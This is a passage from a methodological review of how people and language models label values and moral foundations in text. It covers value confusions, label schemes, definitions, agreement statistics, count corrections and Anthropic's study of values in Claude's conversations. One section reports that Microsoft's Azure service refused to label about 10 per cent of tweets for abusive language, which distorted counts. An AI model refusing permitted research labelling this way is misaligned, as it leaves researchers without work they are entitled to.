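Ambiguous texts don't explain most of the errors. On the 611 texts where both people had confirmed the reference value, the models' first choices were right 70.6 per cent of the time, barely more than on the full set. All eight confusions that recurred across models also appeared in these texts.

Models differed greatly in how often they confused particular values. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled universalism as benevolence in 80 per cent of cases. SOLAR-10.7B labelled hedonism as stimulation in 71 per cent, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled stimulation as hedonism in 66 per cent. A researcher who switched between SOLAR and Granite halfway through a project could find a large shift in values caused only by the change of model.

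### Nineteen values, ten, four or one

If annotators mostly confuse neighbouring values, merging those values should make labels more reliable. Scharfbillig and colleagues' alpha was slightly higher, by 0.06, with ten values than with nineteen. In the Russian study, the models' first choices fell in the right one of Schwartz's four groups 82.0 per cent of the time and matched the exact value 68.3 per cent of the time.

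But every merged list still has boundaries, and neighbouring values can fall on opposite sides of them. Of the models' errors on the Russian texts, 55.5 per cent crossed from one of the four groups to another. These errors didn't cancel out, so the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. Merging can also make a disagreement look worse. If Ana labels "healthy boundaries" in the constructed reply as self-direction and Ben labels it as personal security, merging puts Ana's label in openness to change and Ben's in conservation, which are opposite groups.

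Merging labels also removes distinctions that may matter. With four groups, helping one's mother and helping strangers are both labeled self-transcendence, so annotators can no longer confuse benevolence with universalism, but the labels no longer record the difference. Splitting a label adds distinctions. With the separate labels for equality and proportionality that Trager and colleagues used, an annotator could distinguish advice that all three siblings should do the same amount of caring from advice that whoever does the most should inherit the most. Under a single fairness label, both would be labeled the same way.

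Texts written to express one value often seem to express more than one. Chen, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the items in three psychological questionnaires, where each item is meant to measure a single value or moral dimension. The model gave more than one label to 4 of the 30 items about moral foundations, 12 of the 42 about morality as cooperation (a theory with seven dimensions), and 17 of the 40 about Schwartz's ten values. For example, it labelled an item about a person who is curious and tries to understand all sorts of things as both self-direction, which the item is meant to measure, and stimulation. The researchers suggest that distinct items become harder to write as the number of values grows. Another explanation is that neighbouring values overlap in Schwartz's theory, so even carefully written items may express more than one.

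The coarsest list has one label, for whether a text expresses any value. Yeste and Rosso tested this on the news and manifesto sentences that Scharfbillig and colleagues had collected, machine-translated into English where necessary. A small model trained on the task reached an F1 of 0.73 for detecting any value. For identifying which of the nineteen values a sentence expressed, the average F1 was 0.28 at first, 0.32 after they adjusted how confident the model had to be before assigning a label, and 0.33 when they combined several models.

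The model scores much higher at detecting whether a sentence expresses any value than at identifying which of the nineteen values it expresses, mostly because the labels differ in how common they are. About half of the sentences express a value, so marking every sentence would give an F1 of 0.67. A single value appears in only about 3 per cent of sentences on average, so marking every sentence for it would give about 0.06. The model improved on these baselines more for the nineteen values than for detecting any value.

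Yeste and Rosso also tried using the detector as a filter, so that a second model named values only in the sentences that passed. This did not help, because any value in a sentence the filter missed was lost. They had a similar result with broader groups in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026). Choosing a group first and then a value within it gave no reliable improvement, since a wrong group rules out the right value. The easiest pair of groups to detect, growth and self-protection, reached an average F1 of 0.58. For another pair, social and personal focus, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.57 after they adjusted the confidence needed to assign a label, a setting researchers may not think of as part of the label scheme.

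### One label, several or a rating

Suppose Ana and Ben both think that sentence 5 of the constructed reply, which recommends the job and regular visits, expresses achievement and caring about equally. If they may choose only one value, Ana might choose achievement and Ben caring, which counts as complete disagreement. If they may choose several, they would both choose achievement and caring, and their labels would match.

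In the Russian study, accepting any of a model's three choices instead of only the first raised the score from 0.683 to 0.892. Some of that gain is automatic, because random guessing would succeed 30 per cent of the time instead of 10. The people could choose only one value, so the study can't show how many of their disagreements came from ranking the same two values differently.

Asking about each value separately can also change the labels, at least for models. Chen, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about the five moral foundations in the Reddit comments labelled by Trager and colleagues, either one at a time or all at once. Asking about all five together raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. The researchers think the model benefits from considering the labels together. F1 also rose, by 0.09 to 0.29, when they asked about one foundation but supplied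 the model's earlier answers for the other four. Another possible reason is that the model says yes too readily when asked about a single foundation. For a foundation as rare as sanctity, even a small share of wrong yes answers would greatly reduce F1.

When annotators can choose several labels, researchers may want to use Schwartz's theory to correct unlikely combinations. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested a rule that favours combinations of neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle and penalises opposite ones. The resulting labels fitted the circle better with no loss in F1, though the researchers had chosen the settings partly to preserve F1. Describing the circle in the prompt of a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, changed its labels but did not match this result.

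For advice, such a rule could remove the combinations of labels that a researcher is looking for. Achievement and caring are opposites under it, so it would count against giving sentence 5 both labels, even though the sentence is a compromise between them. Yeste and Rosso made the rule a penalty instead of a ban because real texts do express conflicts between values. In the news and manifestos they studied, the sentences that expressed any value had only 1.13 values on average, so there were few conflicts that the rule could cause to be mislabeled. Such conflicts are probably much more common in advice about dilemmas.

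Using ratings avoids the choice between one label and several, but requires a different measure of success. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used 4,503 of the posts from Epstein and colleagues' study. On that study's scale from 0 to 6, a language model's typical error (root mean squared) against the average rating was 1.45 points, compared with 1.74 for an individual person. These errors don't measure how often the model would have chosen the right value if it had to pick one, so we can't compare them with the 68.3 per cent from the Russian study.

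### What annotators take a label to mean

In ordinary English, benevolence is goodwill towards anyone, but Schwartz limits it to people one is close to. A model given only the word "benevolence" could easily apply the ordinary meaning and so label universalism as benevolence, the most common error in the Russian study. The people in that study had Schwartz's definitions and the models did not, which may explain part of the difference between them. Chetvergov and colleagues acknowledge that including definitions might change which values the models confuse.

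A codebook's definitions can also move the boundary between two values. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* claims to use Schwartz's values, but it defines benevolence as promoting "kindness and goodwill toward others", without mentioning the close relationships in Schwartz's definition. An annotator using that definition could correctly label a donation to strangers abroad as benevolence, while one using Schwartz's would label it as universalism.

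Adding definitions to a prompt doesn't always help. Chen, Sun and colleagues found that definitions of the moral foundations made no significant improvement. For morality as cooperation, the prompt with definitions scored best on four of the seven dimensions, and the prompt without them scored best on two. They suggest the two theories may differ because models saw less about morality as cooperation in training, or because its dimensions are harder to understand. Most of the dimensions appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of the texts, so the comparison rests on few examples.

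Explanations seem to help more when they address the boundary in question. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), Yeste and Rosso gave three language models one-line definitions of all nineteen values. They then added two passages from a collection of 58, which included fuller definitions, annotation advice and contrasts between neighbouring values. Passages chosen for their similarity to the sentence being labelled raised each model's average F1 by 0.018 to 0.028. Randomly chosen passages, which they tried with Google's Gemma 3 12B, made little or no difference.

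Even relevant passages can lead a model to label sentences wrongly. In one example, a smaller model trained on the task received passages about societal security with a news article on migration. The passages helped it label a minister's argument that living standards depend on immigration, but it also added societal security to another sentence, where the reference label was only conformity to rules. Among the sentences whose labels changed when this model received the extra passages, the labels became fully correct for 23 per cent and stopped being correct for 20 per cent.

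The best evidence on mismatched definitions concerns toxic language rather than values. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine models to label posts and comments from five datasets, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content. In some runs, the models received a definition written for a different dataset. With narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group such as a race or religion, they marked too few texts, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With the broadest definitions, they marked too many, by 9 to 13 points. The models' average stated confidence stayed between 85 and 91 per cent, so it could not be used to detect a wrong definition.

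Giving models the correct definition of a label, rather than just its name, raised average accuracy from 80.3 to 82.0 per cent. Across the different prompts, extra instructions or examples corrected 34.8 per cent of the errors that models had made with the name alone, and fewer of those made with high confidence.

Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar its explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately (correlation 0.41, after allowing for differences between datasets). A researcher could do the same with values by asking every annotator, human or model, to explain benevolence before they start labeling.

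They conclude that the wording of a definition matters more than the choice of model, citing a spread in accuracy of 17 percentage points across definitions and 5 across models. The larger figure appears to come from a single dataset of news comments. Averaged over the five datasets, the spreads were nearly the same, with accuracy ranging from 76.4 to 82.6 per cent across definitions and from 76.8 to 82.3 per cent across models. Their advice to test several plausible definitions before labelling everything doesn't depend on this comparison. For benevolence, that could mean labelling the same sample twice, once with the limit to close relationships and once without it, and reporting both counts.

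## Language models as annotators of values

To use a language model as an annotator, a researcher includes the codebook in the prompt, the input the model receives before it answers. The researcher writes the instructions, sets the answer format, sends each text to the model one or more times, and combines the results into a label.

Studies differ widely in the texts they use and what they label. Skorski and Landowska labelled tweets, Reddit comments and news segments for moral foundations. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a labeller that rates the values expressed in posts on X so that people can reorder their feeds by those values. Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, looked for the most prominent values in long interviews. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*,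 repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science papers, but only a few of those tasks resemble labelling values.

| Study | Instructions | Answer | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skorski and Landowska | A few lines, no definitions | True or false for each of five foundations | Correct labels estimated from all annotators |
| *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* | Definitions of 19 values, two labelled posts | Rating from 0 to 6 for each value | Average rating from at least four people |
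| Kostina and colleagues | Request to rank ten values, in four wordings | Three most important values | Majority vote of six experts |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Codebook with a definition and classification rules | Yes or no for one concept | Three people, one at a time |

A fixed answer format, such as true or false for each foundation, avoids ambiguous blanks, but some services still refuse to label certain texts. In a side experiment by Skorski and Landowska, Microsoft's Azure service rejected about 10 per cent of the tweets for abusive or sexual language. Abusive tweets probably contain more moral condemnation than average, so leaving them out would distort a count. Refusals affected less than 1 per cent of the texts in the study's main results.

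### Changing the prompt

The wording of the prompt can change how much a model marks. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) gave five models seven prompts each and asked them to find moralisations, which are passages that invoke moral values to justify a demand. The texts were in German and included parliamentary debates and letters to the editor. Detailed instructions reduced false alarms but made the models miss more moralisations, and adding examples did the opposite.

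On 150 of the passages, the models marked 59 per cent as moralising. Three experts from the project averaged 38 per cent, and two students with a few months' experience marked 23 to 24 per cent, although everyone had the same detailed instructions. In the project's reference labels, the figure was 49 per cent, about midway between the models' and the experts'.

Nakamura and colleagues tested which parts of a prompt matter by switching six components on and off and running all 64 combinations through seven open models. Explicit classification rules raised agreement with people by about 3 percentage points. Telling the model what role to play added about 1 point, and asking it to reason step by step added less than that. These effects are small, but they suggest that time is better spent on the codebook than on prompting techniques.

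### A model's agreement with itself

Calling a model a reliable annotator can mean that it agrees with its own earlier labels, other models, individual people or a consensus label. A model can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another.

A model's agreement with itself is the easiest kind of agreement to measure and the least informative. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, old models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3 per cent of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3 per cent. Their correlations with the average score from nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340. The people's scores correlated at 0.967 with each other, so human disagreement can't be the reason. Llama's scores were too high by an average of 23 points. The models were rating the quality of answers,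 not labelling values, but Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern for moralisations, where the two weakest models were the most consistent across prompts.

A model's inconsistency can sometimes help identify texts that people also find hard to label. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models ten times on each text, using a setting that makes answers vary more. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B changed its label at least once on 11 per cent of the texts where the three human coders agreed and on 41 per cent of those where they disagreed. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 1 and 2 per cent, so its changes were almost no help in identifying hard texts.

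Kostina and colleagues hoped that a model's variation across prompts might mirror disagreement between experts. The typical amount of variation can match the typical amount of disagreement by accident. A small DeepSeek model varied almost exactly as much as the experts did (0.254 against 0.252 on the study's measure), but not on the same values, and it was the worst at identifying the values. Even for Qwen3 30B, which came closest to the experts, the correlation between how much it varied on each value and how much the experts disagreed about that value was only 0.457.

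### Agreement among models

If nine models give a sentence the same label, it is tempting to count this as nine confirmations. But models that learned from similar text often make the same mistakes. For *n* annotators whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, a standard formula gives the number of independent annotators that would provide as much information:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

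In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared each answer with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9 per cent of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have matched it almost always.

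An "error" here means disagreeing with most people. Kohli deliberately included many items that divided the 100 annotators, so some of the shared errors may be minority readings the models share. Even then, the models would be no more independent, since a panel of them could reproduce one reading nine times.

Strong models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two replies where the correct choice was known. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models, with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5. The strong models' errors had little in common with those of the smaller models, so combining them gave more independent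 information. But a majority vote of the three strong models was still more accurate (93.3 per cent) than a mixed panel of eleven (91.5 per cent).

Value labels show the same pattern. All four models in the interview study assigned security more often than the experts did, and voting can't remove a bias that all the models share. However, Kostina and colleagues found that combining three models raised F1 by 8 to 10 points. They measured this gain against the average of the individual models, one of which performed very poorly. Adding the gain to that average gives the combined models an F1 of about 55, slightly below Qwen3's score alone.

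### Agreement with individual people

Nakamura and colleagues did not use a consensus label. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, and 13 models applied the same codebook to 100 texts from each paper. The researchers had no practice round and did not discuss difficult cases. The table shows average alphas, excluding Mistral 7B, the weakest and oldest model.

| Tasks | Between people | Between a model and a person |
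|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks on which people agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven tasks on which people agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Agreement among people on finding moral rhetoric, one of the tasks closest to values, had an alpha of 0.46. For emotive rhetoric, alpha was −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

Models and people also struggled with the same texts. In the seven more reliable tasks, models matched a coder on 89 per cent of the texts where the other two coders agreed and on 66 per cent of those where the other two disagreed. For two of the papers, the researchers recruited five specialists in the subject. The specialists agreed with each other 93 per cent of the time on texts that the models labelled alike, but only 60 per cent of the time on texts that the models labelled differently. Random yes/no labels would agree 50 per cent of the time. Disagreement between models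 is therefore an easy way to find texts that need a human reader or a clearer rule.

Clearer rules can greatly improve agreement. When the researchers rewrote one codebook with explicit inclusions, exclusions and advice on mixed cases, alpha between the human annotators rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the human annotators, although two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

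The study also had 165 crowdworkers label 20 texts each. They agreed with the three coders much less than the models did, even on easy texts. In the two papers with specialists, crowdworkers matched the coders on 66 per cent of the texts that were easiest for the models, compared with 96 per cent for the models.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that people and recent models are "observationally equivalent" as annotators. This conclusion is probably too strong. Their coders were untrained, and they acknowledge that a practised team would have set a higher human benchmark. They also based the codebooks on advice about prompting models and drafted them with GPT-5.5. However, the result held for three codebooks written by other researchers. On nostalgic rhetoric, for example, the original coders had an alpha of 0.56 with each other and 0.54 with GPT-5.5.

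Annotators with similar alphas can still produce very different totals. For example, a model that marks too many choices and a person who marks too few can agree equally well with a third annotator.

### Agreement with a consensus label

A model usually looks better when compared with the average or majority of coders than with individual coders. When Nakamura and colleagues replaced individual coders' labels with the majority label, the models' alphas rose by 0.08 on average, although the models' answers had not changed. The researchers note that a majority can override a defensible minority reading.

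The choice of statistic can also make a model look more reliable than it is. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models score the accuracy of answers to questions. Thirty-six correlated at 0.80 or higher with the average of three people's scores, but only 27 of these agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other, or better. A model that is always a little too harsh can correlate perfectly with the average while rarely giving the same score as anyone. Four models agreed with people more than people usually agreed among themselves. Han and colleagues can't say whether these models are more reliable or simplify difficult cases.

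A model can match the majority label more often than any person does and still miss how a minority reads the text. Suppose ten people label 100 replies for whether each favours independence over family duty. Eight read the replies the same way, but each makes ten random mistakes. The other two share Carla's view that limits on caring can help people care for longer, so they answer no on 20 replies where the rest mostly answer yes. The majority label will nearly always follow the eight, who each match it on about 90 replies, while the other two match it on at most 80. A model that has learned the common reading and makes no mistakes matches it on all 100. The model scores highest, but on those 20 replies it never gives the answer that a fifth of the people would give.

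For social media feeds, GPT-4o's ratings of values were 0.95 points from the average human rating on a scale from 0 to 6, while a single person's were 1.07 points from the average of the others. Judging from the errors for each value, people did better than GPT-4o on stimulation, achievement and personal security. For personal security, a single person's error was 0.46 points and GPT-4o's was 0.63. Errors can also be small for values that people rarely see, because a labeller that always answered 0 would be close to the average rating.

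The researchers also tested the labels without relying on consensus. They showed 141 people two versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. People identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1 per cent of trials. The rate ranged from 100 per cent for preserving nature to 47 per cent for interpersonal conformity, which is no better than guessing.

This is good evidence that the highest ratings usually make sense to readers. But each feed contained only the top 20 of about 270 posts, so the test couldn't reveal posts the model had wrongly rated low. Low ratings also need caution, because counting every rating above zero can find values in almost every post. In a later study, the labeller gave 94.4 per cent of 212,663 posts a rating above zero for at least one value.

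Kostina and colleagues used translated transcripts of 12 interviews in China. These were a harder test because people talked for two hours about their hopes, worries and families without being asked to name values. Six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, independently chose the most prominent values in each interview. Agreement between the experts, measured by alpha, was 0.389. A majority vote selected three of Schwartz's ten values for each interview.

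| | F1 for the three values | Similarity of ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One expert against the others | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 50.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 8B | 24.9 | 17.9 |

Both Qwen3 and a typical expert identified fewer than two of the three values on average, while picking three values at random would give an F1 of 30. The models came close to the experts in identifying which values mattered, but not in ranking them. A researcher studying advice may mainly want to know the ranking, since the constructed reply mentions both career and care but gives one of them more weight. Twelve interviews are too few to rank the models with confidence, and the four models are small or old by current standards.

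### The moral foundations study

Skorski and Landowska's study is by far the largest of the four, with 262,681 annotations by 683 people on 106,438 texts. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on all three collections. For each collection, they added one model at a time to the human annotators and used a variant of the Dawid–Skene model to estimate the correct labels and every annotator's error rates together.

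They ranked annotators by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of true cases that an annotator marks and the share of other texts that the annotator leaves unmarked. On single foundations, the three models scored between 72 and 91 per cent, while people averaged between 62 and 76 per cent. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. They ran a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, only on news, where it ranked near the middle for three of the five foundations.

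The models' main advantage was that they missed fewer true cases. On average, they left 19.4 per cent of true cases unmarked (the false negative rate), compared with 52.7 per cent for people. They wrongly marked 16.1 per cent of other texts (the false positive rate), compared with 10.1 per cent for people. The table averages the published rates over the five foundations.

| Text | Annotations | People | False negatives, models | False negatives, people | False positives, models | False positives, people |
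|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 128,454 | 23 trained | 18% | 51% | 19% | 8% |
| Reddit comments | 61,226 | 6 trained | 15% | 50% | 17% | 6% |
| News segments | 73,001 | 654 crowdworkers | 23% | 58% | 13% | 15% |

The models' false positive rate was more than twice that of trained annotators on tweets and about three times as high on Reddit. Skorski and Landowska call the models' rate "slightly higher" than people's, which is true of the overall average only because the crowdworkers wrongly marked so many news segments.

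The rankings also depend on the question. Only six people annotated the Reddit comments, so the models' perfect percentile scores for care mean that they ranked above six annotators. On whether a comment had any moral content, DeepSeek and Llama each ranked last of seven. One wrong mark on any of the five foundations makes a neutral comment count as moral, so a tendency to mark too much lowers a model's score more on this question.

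### Correct labels estimated from the annotators

The error rates are only as accurate as the labels treated as correct, which the statistical model estimated from all the annotators, including the language model under test. This is a serious problem for the news segments, because most had a label from only one person, and the language model's label was often the only other one. When the two conflict, the estimate favours whichever annotator seems more reliable overall. The language model had labelled all 54,867 segments and the average person about 110, so its score on news may partly measure agreement with itself. The problem is smaller for the tweets, which had nearly four human labels each.

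The rule for deciding what counts as correct can even reverse the finding. In an earlier paper, Skorski and Landowska treated a text as expressing a foundation if at least one person had marked it. Under that rule, the models' recall was lower than expected, although under another they seemed to miss much less than people did.

An independent expert mostly sided with the language models, and this check doesn't depend on the statistical model. But it covered only posts where a language model had found much more moral content than people had, so it could reveal what people had missed but not what the models had missed. The paper also doesn't report how often the expert sided with the models. A fairer test would also include posts where people had found more moral content than the models, along with a random sample, and would hide who had assigned which labels.

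Two of Skorski and Landowska's examples suggest that the models were partly right. One comment calls a therapist's behaviour "immoral and extremely disrespectful", and the human annotators plainly missed its moral content, since none of them marked any. But Claude marked all five moral foundations, including sanctity, on the grounds that a therapist's confidentiality is sacred. Another comment scolds someone for not reporting a missing cat as stolen. Claude marked authority because the comment appeals to the police, although calling the police about a theft may just be practical advice.

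Separate evidence also suggests that people miss cases. Three experts on Becker and colleagues' project reread test passages that annotators had first labelled as not moralising and found 278 more moralisations. People probably overlook a lot of moral content, but the figure of 52.7 per cent could be very inaccurate.

### Correcting a count

Labeling errors can make a raw count very misleading, even if the average error rates are right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passages truly express a certain value.

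| | True cases marked | Other passages marked | Total marked | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 40 of 50 | 153 of 950 | 193 | 21% |
| People | 24 of 50 | 96 of 950 | 120 | 20% |

If 5 per cent of passages expressed the value, models would mark about 19 per cent of passages and people about 12 per cent. In both cases only about a fifth of the marks would be right, because passages without the value are so much more common. With the trained Reddit annotators' error rates, nearly a third of people's marks would be right.

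If the error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can recover the true share. Let *s* be the annotator's recall, *f* the false positive rate and *t* the true share. The share of passages that the annotator marks, *m*, is then

*m* = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the models, the formula gives the correct answer, (0.193 − 0.161) / (0.806 − 0.161) = 0.05. It corrects only the total, so a researcher still wouldn't know which of the 193 passages express the value.

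In practice, researchers have to estimate *s* and *f* from a calibration set, a sample that people have labelled carefully, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. For a rare value, the estimate of *f* has to be very precise. An estimate based on 300 calibration passages that lack the value would typically be off by about 2 percentage points, which would change the corrected share in the example from 5 per cent to roughly 2 or 8 per cent.

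The formula can also give a negative share, which is impossible, when an annotator marks fewer passages than the false positive rate predicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of review comments were similar, and set negative results to zero. If an annotator marks nothing, no correction is possible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports this for a judge that found no failures in a batch of AI agents' conversations. It also warns against measuring recall on one unit of text and counting marks on another, so recall for whole replies can't correct a count of sentences.

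Correcting a count with error rates measured on a different kind of text can make it less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. Claude Sonnet 4's false negative rate for loyalty was 8.7 per cent on Reddit, 20.1 per cent on tweets and 44.9 per cent on news, and its false positive rates were 19.5, 18.7 and 10.6 per cent. If 5 per cent of a new set of Reddit comments expressed loyalty, Claude would, at its Reddit error rates, label 23 per cent of the set as expressing it.

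| Error rates taken from | Corrected share of Reddit comments |
|---|---|
| Reddit | 5% |
| Tweets | 7% |
| News | 28% |

In the other direction, if 5 per cent of news segments expressed loyalty, correcting with the Reddit rates would give −9 per cent, which a researcher might report as zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the bias from borrowed rates grows as *s* − *f* shrinks. That difference is 0.645 for the models' average rates and 0.372 for people's, so the same mismatch would bias counts based on human labels even more. Fiedler also used language-model judges to estimate how accurately two other models answered biology questions. The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other, and applying the same error rates to both could make the more accurate model look worse.

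The correction also assumes that every text has one correct label. When some texts don't, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. The low end counts every ambiguous text as a no, and the high end counts every one as a yes. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Carla agreed that 20 of 100 replies favour independence and disagreed about another 20, so the range would be 20 to 40 per cent, rather than either figure alone with no uncertainty.

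## Labelling the outputs of AI assistants

Error rates measured on tweets or news aren't a safe basis for correcting a count of values in an assistant's replies, because replies are a different kind of text and probably harder to label. People choose what to post about, whereas the user's request determines much of what an assistant's reply contains.

### Ordinary help, requested text and unstated choices

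An annotator can easily mistake ordinary help for a value. In *Values in the Wild*, a study of Anthropic's assistant Claude, Huang and colleagues tried their labelling method on a conversation in which a user asked ChatGPT to shorten product names. The method labelled the replies with helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. A stricter version found no values. It counted only those that the assistant stated, and ignored the politeness and professionalism expected of any assistant.

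Counting ordinary helpfulness as a value and leaving it out are both defensible. The team's reviewers struggled to separate standard helpfulness from help that went further, and the researchers kept the everyday values because they make up so much of what Claude expresses. That makes sense for describing Claude, but labelling a shortened product name "helpfulness" is of no use to someone looking for advice that steers users.

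Content that a user requests is hard to label for a different reason. If a user asks for a prayer, religious devotion guides what the assistant writes, but it would be odd to call that devotion the assistant's own view. Huang and colleagues point out that Claude refuses to write content it strongly disagrees with, so writing the prayer implies some acceptance, though not endorsement. Their reviewers found the distinction less clear for real-world text such as marketing copy than for short stories. Suppose the user in the constructed example had asked for a letter telling their mother that they were taking the job. The assistant would defend the move in the letter because the user wanted it to, and an annotator who saw only the letter couldn't know that.

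Assistants also leave many of their values unstated. When a user complains that their job doesn't match their role, the assistant can suggest reshaping the role, which favours personal agency, or treating the mismatch as a chance to learn, which favours professional growth. It can do either without naming the value. In the study, Claude resisted or reframed what the user wanted in only 12 per cent of conversations, but it stated its values more often in those. A codebook limited to explicit statements would therefore draw heavily on those conversations and miss much of the ordinary advice.

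### From 700,000 conversations to 3,307 values

Huang and colleagues began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, nine-tenths of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, placed each conversation on a four-level scale, from questions with a verifiable answer at the lowest level, such as the capital of France, to questions that depend on personal values at the highest, such as whether to change careers. The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations (44 per cent) in the top two levels.

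The constructed reply would easily pass this filter, but some value-laden choices would not. One of the filter's examples of a purely objective request is a compound interest calculation, so it would probably also remove a request to calculate a restaurant bill with a tip. Arunasalam and colleagues found that models and people tipped quite differently on that task.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation. Its prompt told it to look for places where the assistant:

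- endorsed the user's values and helped the user achieve them
- promoted values through its own choices and framing
- raised considerations that the user hadn't mentioned
- redirected or reframed the request.

The model wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, then listed the values it had found, each in one to four words. It had no fixed list to choose from. It did not highlight passages, so each label applies to a whole conversation. To protect users' privacy, the system removed labels that appeared in only one or a few conversations.

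The labelling produced 3,307 different values, with an average of four per conversation. Only 1.4 per cent of conversations had none. The most common values were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3), which together make up almost a quarter of all the labels. Three-quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04 per cent of conversations, or fewer than about 125. The researchers grouped all the values into a hierarchy under five broad categories: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal.

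These percentages depend partly on how the model words its labels. The method also extracted the values that users expressed, and the ten most common include both "clarity" and "clear communication". A small change in wording would move conversations from one label to the other.

The prompt also affects whether a model finds any values in a conversation. When asked for the values that users explicitly stated, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found some in 45 per cent of conversations. When asked how the assistant had responded to users' values, including strongly implied ones, it found user values in 64 per cent of the same sample.

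### Accepting a list of values or writing one

To protect privacy, nobody at Anthropic read the sampled conversations. Six reviewers instead checked the method on conversations that users had submitted as feedback, which may not be typical. To check the filter, they reviewed 90 conversations and agreed with its decision to keep or remove them 97.8 per cent of the time. To check the labels, they reviewed another 80.

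| What the model labelled | Form of the answer | Matched reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Values Claude expressed | Open list | 98.8% |
| Values Claude explicitly stated | Open list | 98.8% |
| Values the user stated | Open list | 93.8% |
| How Claude responded to the user's values | One of seven categories | 90.0% |

A rate of 98.8 per cent corresponds to 79 of the 80 conversations, so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 93 to nearly 100 per cent. A larger difficulty is that the reviewers saw the model's labels and judged whether they were acceptable (*acceptance checking*), rather than assigning their own labels without seeing anyone else's (*blind labelling*).

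Huang and colleagues made the check stricter than a yes or no to each label. They told reviewers to think of the values they would have listed, then check that the model's list covered these well and that its reasoning read neither too much nor too little into the conversation. But the published figure reflects only whether outputs passed. The researchers did not test whether the reviewers agreed with each other, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

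Annotators can have a high acceptance rate even when they agree little and miss many defensible labels. Suppose a careful reader would defend twelve labels for a conversation, and each annotator lists four of them. Every list is acceptable, so the acceptance rate is 100 per cent. If two annotators choose their four independently and at random, they will share an average of 4 × 4 / 12 = 1.33 labels. Their average agreement is 1.33 / 4, or 0.33, and each has missed two-thirds of the defensible labels.

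A reviewer would probably accept "financial security, career advancement, emotional validation, healthy boundaries" as labels for the constructed reply, but might equally accept "realism, ambition, empathy, balance". Neither list would remind the reviewer of the brother and sister, because the reply doesn't mention them.

The check therefore gives good evidence that most of Claude's labels are defensible, but little evidence that the percentages are accurate. If transparency belongs in 30 per cent of conversations and the model lists it in only 17 per cent, reviewers could still accept nearly every list, because a list without transparency may look reasonable. The lower rate in the last row of the table fits this explanation. The label there is a single choice from seven categories, which gives reviewers a definite answer to disagree with, and they had most trouble with degrees of support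 or resistance.

Seeing a model's answer may also change what people think. In the experiment by Khadar and colleagues, people changed some of their labels after discussing them with a language model and became much more confident. This is only indirect evidence about Anthropic's reviewers, but they also read the model's reasoning for each list of labels before accepting or rejecting the list.

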